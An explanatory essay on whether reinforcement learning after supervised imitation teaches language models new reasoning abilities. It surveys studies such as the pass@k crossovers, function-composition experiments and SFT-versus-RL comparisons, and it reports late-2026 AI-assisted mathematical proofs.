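DeepSeek used far more computing to pretrain R1's base model than it used for RL. The company reported about 2.66 million GPU hours for pretraining. R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data together took 147,000 hours on the same type of chip, or about 5.5% as much.

RL's share of training compute has since grown at some companies. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL on the scale of pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model, which includes RL, had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. But the K2 Team's 2026 figures show that RL has not overtaken pretraining everywhere.

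Models that undergo more RL may also be pretrained on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model estimated that a given amount of training computation produces the lowest loss with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In an April 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, presented an estimate that today's models may use 100 times that ratio because of RL. This is an outsider's estimate, but there is a plausible economic reason for it. RL requires a model to generate an enormous number of attempts, which costs less with a smaller model, so a developer who plans a lot of RL can save money by choosing a smaller model and pretraining it on more text.

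## Whether reinforcement adds new abilities or selects old ones

Patel's argument assumes that a model learns something worthwhile from experience after its initial training by imitation. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that RL makes a language model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce but teaches it little that is new. If they are right, combining the two kinds of learning would still be useful, but the text the model had imitated would limit which problems it could solve.

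### When the base model catches up

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all, because one success is enough.

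They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained with RL. In mathematics, the base models included three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests ranged from the school-level problems of GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition. They made similar comparisons in programming and on questions about images, though most of those models had undergone SFT before RL.

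The RL-trained models did better with only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts each. Even an RL-trained model that started nearly 30% ahead ended up behind. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

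Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 40% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

GRPO makes this kind of trade likely. With eight attempts per problem, all eight fail on the second problem 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from it. The first problem gives a useful mix of successes and failures 98% of the time. Training therefore strengthens the methods that solve the first problem, and those that solve the second can become rarer because the same weights handle both. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256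 fell.

For a user who wants one good answer, the RL model is still much better. The loss matters to someone who has a checker and can run many attempts. It also matters for further training, since later rounds of RL will produce fewer successes to learn from.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the RL model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own more typical answers. The researchers concluded that the base model already contained the reasoning. This is weak evidence because two problems are a small sample and because perplexity averages over every token. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

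The same study found that distillation, here SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, raised a small model's pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher but not from current forms of RL. However, the teacher had itself been trained with a great deal of RL, and the experiment can't show whether its reasoning came from its much larger base model or whether RL added some of it.

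### What RL selects from

The developers of the Qwen models have not disclosed all their pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell which methods RL had to choose from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch on open data. The pretraining text included worked solutions in formats that a program could recognise: short Python programs from the TinyGSM dataset, a different style of code from OpenMathInstruct1, and prose from OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then applied RL on GSM8K problems, rewarding correct final answers.

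The small model was writing nearly all its answers in one format before it finished its first pass through the problems. This was usually the most accurate format, even if another was more common at first. In one run, the model began by writing 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but converged on TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format instead, although its TinyGSM-format answers had been more accurate before RL. It ended up worse than the model from the first run. RL can therefore settle on the less accurate of two formats if the model has learned that format well enough through imitation.

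Selection explains much of the improvement here but not all of it, because RL also improved a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, which had no other format to choose. Pass@64 fell slightly during the main run. A stronger KL penalty kept more variety and held pass@64 steady, with little loss of accuracy. However, Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty does not reliably prevent the decline.

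*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign of selection. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a reward model without reference answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on mathematics problems with a checker raised it to 79.8%. Because chat training helped almost as much as mathematics training, the model probably had most of the ability already. But the reward model may also recognise sound reasoning and so teach some of it. Both trained models outperformed the base model on recent AIME problems at every k up to 32, but 32 attempts are too few to test for the crossovers at larger k that Yue and colleagues reported.

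### Lucky guesses and short training runs

One possible objection to the pass@k results is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of six problems, excluding an unclear case, and the RL model did for four of six. These samples are small, but luck seems to have helped both models. The base models also caught up in programming, where guessing almost never works because a program has to pass every test. Lucky guesses may distort the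 AIME results, but they don't explain the overall pattern.

The length of training is a more serious concern. Supporters of RL often cite ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that long training can let a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. The 2026 paper's own experiment helps explain why length might matter.

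In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to reduce a long string to one letter, using rules that replace groups of letters with single letters. The model has only 256 tokens in which to write its steps. Harder problems don't fit in that space if the model applies one rule at a time, so it needs shortcuts that combine several steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" directly. The pretraining data showed only single steps.

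With 1,024 attempts at each, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After RL, it reliably solved such problems with 16 attempts. But valid shortcuts of this kind began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and became more common than single steps only around round 12,500. Researchers who stopped early would have seen RL only strengthen behaviors the model already had. One of the programming models in Yue and colleagues' study had trained for only 832 steps. Steps in such different experiments aren't directly comparable, but short runs are poor evidence about what longer ones can do.

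Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers, a method called rejection fine-tuning. It improved faster than RL at first and then levelled off. The model attempted plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. The explanation lies in what each method does with failures. Suppose n attempts in a group of G succeed. Let k₊ be the number of successes that contain a particular shortcut, and k₋ the number of failures that contain it. GRPO then changes the frequency of the shortcut in proportion to

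k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes, where it happens to do no harm, and in 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the 2 that contain the shortcut. In this puzzle, therefore, RL succeeded by being more selective, not by trying more things.

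A similar result appeared when Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, was trained to simplify logical circuits. After GRPO, the model could produce valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

A direct way to look for a new ability is to teach a model two skills without showing it how to combine them, then see whether it learns to do so through RL. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 functions that change a string of letters. For instance, one removes vowels and another appends a reversed copy of the string. Applied in that order, they turn "banana" into "bnn" and then "bnnnnb".

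Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what it did. The training had two stages:

1. The model saw a function's definition and worked out its result for many strings. The researchers kept correct answers, removed the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples. It now had to remember what each function did.
2. The model practised on problems with hidden definitions, and a program checked only the final string. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that it had not practised with in this stage.

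The results depended on both the problems and the training method:

| Second stage | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%. Before this training, most of the model's errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying only one of the functions. Afterwards it no longer made that mistake, and its remaining errors usually came from applying one function wrongly.

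Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. A model that had learned basic Countdown steps by SFT solved 17% of the three-number problems. After RL on string functions alone, it solved 35%. The same RL did not help a model that had not learned the basic steps.

With one or two functions, the RL model's lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so RL was unlikely to teach anything new, and that averaging over easy and hard problems hid the difference between them.

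How new the skill was is debatable. With enough attempts, the model could already solve many two-function problems before RL, and Llama's pretraining included a great deal of computer code, in which one function often takes the result of another. RL selected the model's successes on two-function problems and strengthened a general habit that also worked with three or four functions. The model had almost always failed those harder problems before, so solving them was a new ability.

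Other researchers disagree about whether a model must train on problems that combine skills before it can solve them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills raised accuracy on each above 69% in many cases, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any combined problems in training. Yet *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports success without them. After RL on separate families of programming tasks that involved simulating moving boxes, a model solved 60–70% of the problems in some unseen combinations, compared with almost none before.

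*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests instead that the ability to combine skills comes from SFT. RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if SFT had included two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the separate skills. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reaches a similar conclusion in experiments on writing programs from 119 basic operations.

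There is more agreement about which tasks to train on. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, and warns that training each skill separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. This suggests that a model that has to search a database and then update a calendar should be trained on the whole task.

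### Controlling pretraining as well as RL

The disagreement is hard to resolve with models like Llama and Qwen because nobody outside the companies knows everything they were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. (Xiang Yue is not the Yue of the pass@k study.) They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, so they could set the number of operations and change the story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

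Researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then trained them using GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of several ranges of difficulty. On problems like those from pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which confirms Yue and colleagues' result under a stricter test. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. The benefit extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly solve. Practising on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not have this effect.

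Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second kind of story. The model saw only the simplest two-operation problems in that setting. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the model's reasoning over to the new setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model therefore needed a little imitation in the new setting, but the examples could be much simpler than the problems it eventually solved.

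Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and RL. Using most or all of it for mid-training worked best on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but using 80% for RL worked better on the hardest problems. On those, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%, so the two kinds of learning complemented each other in this setting.

### When demonstrations supply nearly all the gain

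RL can also contribute almost nothing. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct diagnose failed AI training runs. The model read settings and log excerpts, then had to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program gave partial credit for each part. The benchmark had 1,877 synthetic tasks, including 1,200 for training.

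On 241 test tasks that differed in form from the training tasks, the average scores were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| RL only | 37.0 |
| SFT on demonstrations | 85.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.8 |

Demonstrations added 51.5 points. On the more complex test tasks, RL after SFT added 0.33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68. On tasks more like those in training, RL's contribution was too small to distinguish from zero.

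Sagtani and Garg suggest an explanation that fits how GRPO works. SFT left the model making consistent mistakes. On 89 of the 163 test tasks it had not mastered, its three attempts received the same score. Demonstrations may therefore have removed most of the within-group variation that GRPO needs, though the researchers did not test this directly.

The study is a useful warning against crediting RL with what SFT achieved, but it provides little evidence about RL at scale. Its RL run made 7,680 attempts (60 steps of 128), while R1-Zero made more than five million. The demonstrations were also unusually good, because they came from the program that generated the tasks and had every answer. Nobody has perfect demonstrations for unsolved problems, where an ability to learn from results would matter most.

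### Three situations in which RL behaves differently

Qu argues that the question of whether RL creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Qu asks how often the model produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each of the necessary steps on its own. This gives three main regimes:

| Regime | State of the base model | What to expect from RL | Evidence |
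|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Knows the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions | A large rise in pass@1, little or none at large k | Yue and colleagues |
| Composition-limited | Knows the steps but rarely or never combines them | New combinations, if a few attempts succeed | Yuan and colleagues |
| Acquisition-limited | Lacks at least one step | Little or nothing until the model sees examples | Zhang and colleagues, at very low exposure |

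Qu's experiments with two operations on strings of digits include cases near both ends of this range. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 300 worked examples combining the operations solved 75.1% of the test problems on the first attempt before RL. RL raised this to 98.8%, while pass@64 rose only from 89.3% to 100%. For a version trained on 100 such examples, RL raised pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, making many more problems solvable within 64 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the operations, with no examples combining them, scored zero before and after RL.

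The three regimes reconcile most of the studies. The pass@k results come from problems that base models already solve fairly often, while the gains at large k come from slightly harder problems. A few early successes, like those that let Gemma learn without worked examples in Qu's tests, could explain the disagreement over whether SFT must include combined examples.

One of Qu's results fits less well. Some models learned the second operation only from 300 worked combinations and almost always failed when asked to do it alone. RL nevertheless raised their accuracy on combinations from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Testing each step separately can therefore miss a skill that a model shows only when combining steps. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the steps gives better predictions than counting complete solutions. There is also no principled way yet to set the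 boundaries between regimes, so sorting finished studies into them is easier than predicting the result of a new one.

Part of the dispute is also over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model could already produce any solution that RL finds. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new either, since its random starting network could have played a perfect game by accident. Yue and colleagues recognise this and restrict their claim to numbers of attempts that are practical to run. Under that restriction, RL adds an ability when a solution that used to appear once in a billion attempts becomes common.

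### The Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem

In these experiments, the researchers already had the answers. But in late 2026, models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning solved two problems that no person had been able to solve.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. Lean's community certified it as correct a day later, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

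On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem and lists Claude as its author. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, a large class of transformations, on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. It asks whether every such operator maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero vector alone, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

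Neither proof appeared in any human text, so a model that starts by imitating people can go beyond what people know, at least in mathematics. Lucky guesses don't explain this result, because a proof checker tests every step, not just a final number.

It is unclear from the proofs how much RL contributed. Imitation may have supplied every individual step, with RL only making good steps more likely. Even so, over a long argument, RL could have given the model the ability to find proofs that it couldn't find in practice before. Suppose a proof depends on 20 unusual steps, and the base model would take each of them one time in ten. It would find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is far too many to run. If RL raised the probability of each step to one half, the model would succeed about once in a million attempts, and at 0.9 it would succeed 12% of the time.

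Measuring RL's contribution would require giving the base model and the finished model the same problems and the same number of attempts. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic doesn't release its base models. They would also need to know how much RL the models received, which problems the models trained on, and whether the models kept learning while working on these two problems. The model also had human help with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The invariant subspace result is better evidence of what a model can find by itself.

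Sutton had told Patel more than a year earlier, before either proof existed, that mathematics is "more like standard planning" than like learning about the physical world, so he did not make this distinction in response to the proofs. If he is right, the proofs resemble AlphaGo's victories, in which exact rules let a program that began with human examples surpass people. They are not evidence that a model trained in the same way could discover how patients respond to a new drug, where no program can compute the answer.

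But the proofs count against Sutton's expectation that starting from human knowledge holds a system back, since it has not kept models from going beyond people in mathematics, where he accepts that a model can have a real goal. Mathematics also takes more than computing consequences. A program can derive true statements from axioms forever without reaching one that anybody wants to know. To find a proof, it has to select promising steps from countless valid ones, and these models learned to do that from human mathematics, their own practice, or both.

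## Whether starting from human data limits later learning

Sutton's claim that starting from human knowledge turns out badly could mean that the model keeps human habits that stop it from finding better ones, or that its developers stay attached to human data after better methods exist. Sutton gave Patel the second explanation. The first is easier to test, because experimenters can give copies of one model different amounts of imitation learning and then train them all with the same RL.

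Most of these experiments vary SFT but not pretraining. It matters which of the two, if either, limits later learning, because a developer could shorten or skip SFT fairly easily, but nobody has a replacement for pretraining.

### Memorising and generalising

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on one set of rules and tested it on another. In their card game, the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on giving directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

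The model first went through some SFT. One copy then continued with SFT and another with RL, using equal amounts of computing. These are the results under the changed rules, with navigation scored per step:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
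| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More imitation made the model worse at everything except the exact task in the examples. But the RL model could also revise its answers after feedback from the checker. On the text version of the card game, RL improved the score under the changed rules by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

RL also needed some SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule when tested on a different one, and RL could not correct this. This looks like the lock-in Sutton describes, but RL used the same rule as the SFT examples, so training kept rewarding the habit.

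Later work suggests that narrow examples caused much of the memorising. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) returned to the card game and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models that always saw the same instructions during SFT learned to ignore them. Varying the instructions fixed this, and examples with step-by-step reasoning helped the models solve harder versions of the puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' SFT examples contained no long reasoning.

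RL and SFT also differ in how much data they use. In RL, a model may learn from many solutions to each problem, while SFT often supplies only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference for Qwen models in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct solutions as RL, and it generalised as well as RL when the data for both came from the same total number of attempts. When the solutions also came from a careful mix of sources, SFT generalised better than RL. A model that imitates a few similar examples may therefore fail to generalise beyond them, but imitation does not always have this limit.

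### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

Developers often start RL from whichever fine-tuned model scores best on their tests. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, checked whether this is a good way to choose. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the number and length of SFT examples and the number of passes through them, then applied GRPO and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics test sets.

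For Llama-3-8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Models that did better after SFT therefore still tended to finish ahead, but there were many exceptions:

- A Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for four passes through the same examples, while its score after RL stopped improving after two.
- Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but left RL with less to add, and the final model was worse than one trained on solutions of varying length.
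- For Qwen3-4B, repeated passes raised the SFT score far above the base model's and lowered the score after RL.

For example, suppose a test has ten problems. Model A always solves six and never solves the other four, while model B solves each problem half the time. A scores 60% and B scores 50%, so a developer would choose A. But every group of attempts by A is all correct or all wrong, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per problem, more than 99% of B's groups are mixed, and B could in principle learn to solve all ten.

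Pass@64 distinguishes these two models, and it also predicted results after RL much better than ordinary accuracy did. When Kang and colleagues compared SFT datasets, using pass@64 instead of ordinary accuracy raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order after RL from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for Mistral, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When only the amount of training varied, the loss on unseen worked examples predicted the results about as well as pass@64. A rising loss is a sign that the model has begun to memorise.

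The experiment provides little evidence about whether human knowledge is the problem. Other AI models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions for the Llama experiments. The Llama and Mistral models had also already been through their developers' post-training, so the experiment measured the effect of additional SFT. The harm came from repetition and lack of variety, which could occur no matter who wrote the examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the benefit of SFT before RL conditional and cites evidence that RL works better from an early SFT checkpoint than from a late one.

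### RL at different points in pretraining

To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers need a model whose whole history they control. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they tried four kinds of further training:

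1. RL alone, with a reward for the correct final answer.
2. SFT on one worked solution per problem.
3. SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem.
4. SFT followed by RL.

RL helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did better than SFT when scored on one solution per problem, and about as well as SFT followed by RL. But RL was unreliable between 4 and 10 billion tokens. Some runs never improved, though they differed from successful ones only in their random seed, and the reported scores leave out the failed runs.

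SFT on single solutions lowered scores on six general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model left them almost unchanged. RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas direct RL raised both.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing that other researchers have blamed on RL, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In the pass@k study by Yue, Chen and colleagues, the mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL, and their base models still solved more problems when given enough attempts. Many of those crossovers came after more than 32 attempts, the most that Bansal and colleagues measured. SFT on all 23 solutions also produced a higher pass@32 than RL did, so varied examples widened the model's range more than learning from its own attempts did.

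The pretraining results point the other way from Sutton's prediction. The more problems a pretrained model could solve within several attempts, the better it did after RL. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL did worse than SFT. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, started with a higher score but did not improve more from RL. Further imitation, in the form of 10 billion more pretraining tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning, made the smaller model improve much more from RL, which then matched SFT.

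These models were far too weak for human habits to be their main limitation. Sutton's claim is about a learner that has absorbed what people know and has to go beyond it, and an experiment of this size can't reach that point. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues found better evidence of harm from pretraining. In their small models, extra examples of one solution format led RL to settle on that format, although another had been more accurate. But the developer could have avoided that by changing the mix of pretraining text.

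### A demonstration inside the RL update

If SFT can narrow a model and RL can't start without successes, a natural response is to use both signals at once. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, do this with a method called LUFFY. It adds a demonstration to the group of attempts that GRPO compares:

1. For each problem, take one correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, and have the model write seven of its own.
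2. Give each of the eight solutions a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward to get the advantages. (LUFFY leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)
4. Raise the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, using a special weight for the tokens of the demonstration.
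5. Move to new problems and repeat.

The influence of the demonstration depends on how well the model is already doing:

| The model's successes in 7 attempts | Advantage of the demonstration | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | none to score | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

If the model fails every time, it would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO, but here it learns mostly by imitating the demonstration. As it improves, it learns more from its own successes, and once it always succeeds, the demonstration has no effect.

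The special weight in step 4 is there because the usual RL weight is π, the probability the model already gives a token. The least likely tokens of the demonstration would have almost no effect, though one of them might be the very step the model is missing. LUFFY passes π through the function f(π) = π / (π + 0.1), which changes the weight on ∇ log π to

0.1 · π / (π + 0.1)²

A token with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.01, ten times the usual, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.09, a tenth of the usual. Training therefore concentrates on the less familiar parts of the demonstration. Without this change, performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off at about that of RL alone.

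Yan and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics test sets, compared with 45.5% for RL alone and 48.2% for SFT followed by RL. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. Its reward fell to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily under LUFFY.

### Examples only where the model fails

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReLIFT, a method that applies RL and SFT in separate steps. The researchers first sorted 1,000 problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. RL worked better than SFT on the easier problems, while SFT worked better on the ones the model never solved. However, SFT also made the model fail some problems it had been able to solve.

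ReLIFT therefore trains mainly by RL and identifies problems on which every attempt fails. It collects a correct solution to each, from a stronger model or a person, and runs one step of SFT once it has enough solutions for a batch. It used 8,640 of about 46,000 available demonstrations. Ma and colleagues reported an average of 52.6% on five mathematics test sets and one general test, 6.7 points above earlier RL methods.

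Context Bootstrapped RL, which gradually withdraws solved examples from the prompt, is another way to help a model that keeps failing. Agashe and colleagues found that it works with more than one RL algorithm, though not on every task. With an algorithm called RLOO, it helped greatly on three of the five puzzles, raising success from 20% to 67% at sorting words, from 23% to 66% at the 24 game, and from 64% to 90% at spelling words backwards. On the one puzzle where the researchers varied how often the model saw examples at the start of training, showing them half the time worked better than showing them much more or less often. With too many examples, the model explores too little on its own.

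Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler mixture, changing the weights at every step by the average of an RL update and an SFT update. Among the methods that used a single solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every stage of pretraining, without the loss of general ability that SFT caused. But pass@1 was lower than with SFT or RL alone.

### The bug that made mixing look better

Many of the gains reported for mixed methods came from comparisons with faulty SFT. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced most of the problem to DeepSpeed, a widely used program for training large networks. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in memory, DeepSpeed splits it into pieces and adds up their gradients. From September 2024, one common configuration silently used only the gradient from the first piece. A smaller bug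 in another program gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%.

The mixed methods ran on different software, so the main bug weakened only the SFT models they competed against. With correct SFT, the order changed. These are averages on the same six mathematics test sets, all with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Average |
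|---|---|
| SFT followed by RL, as first reported for comparison with LUFFY | 48.2% |
| LUFFY, as first reported | 50.1% |
| Hybrid Post-Training, as first reported | 52.7% |
| Corrected SFT alone | 52.2% |
| Corrected SFT followed by RL | 57.0% |

ReLIFT also did no better than corrected SFT alone, which averaged 53.8% on the six tests for which Ma and colleagues reported 52.6% with ReLIFT. The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five mathematics sets, while the best mixed method, Hybrid Post-Training, averaged 21.5%. Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL if it had been through SFT, but almost none at the start of training with LUFFY or ReLIFT.

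Lv and colleagues' comparison, in which their hybrid beat SFT followed by GRPO, is therefore weak evidence for mixing the signals. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm how that team had run its SFT, but the corrected sequence scores higher than the hybrid. Patel's broader point holds up well, since RL added almost five points to a properly trained SFT model. The two kinds of learning complement each other, and running them one after the other works at least as well as the more elaborate methods these researchers tested. They did not try a mixed method on top of a good SFT model, which might do better.

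The corrected runs also help to answer whether SFT does lasting damage. After SFT on mathematics, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice science questions, which is no better than guessing. RL on mathematics then raised the score to 40.6%, about the same as the 40.4% that Yan and colleagues reported for RL without SFT. SFT therefore did not keep RL from reaching the same score. Kang and colleagues' warning still applies to SFT that makes too many passes over the data or uses examples with too little variety.

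### Reward during pretraining

Some researchers want to bring RL into pretraining itself, so that the model doesn't spend trillions of tokens purely on imitation. Bansal and colleagues describe a group of methods that have the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Qingxiu Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model earns a reward if its prediction is right. RLP, from Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues, scores how much the reasoning helped:

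reward = log p(next token, given the text and the reasoning) − log p(next token, given the text alone)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

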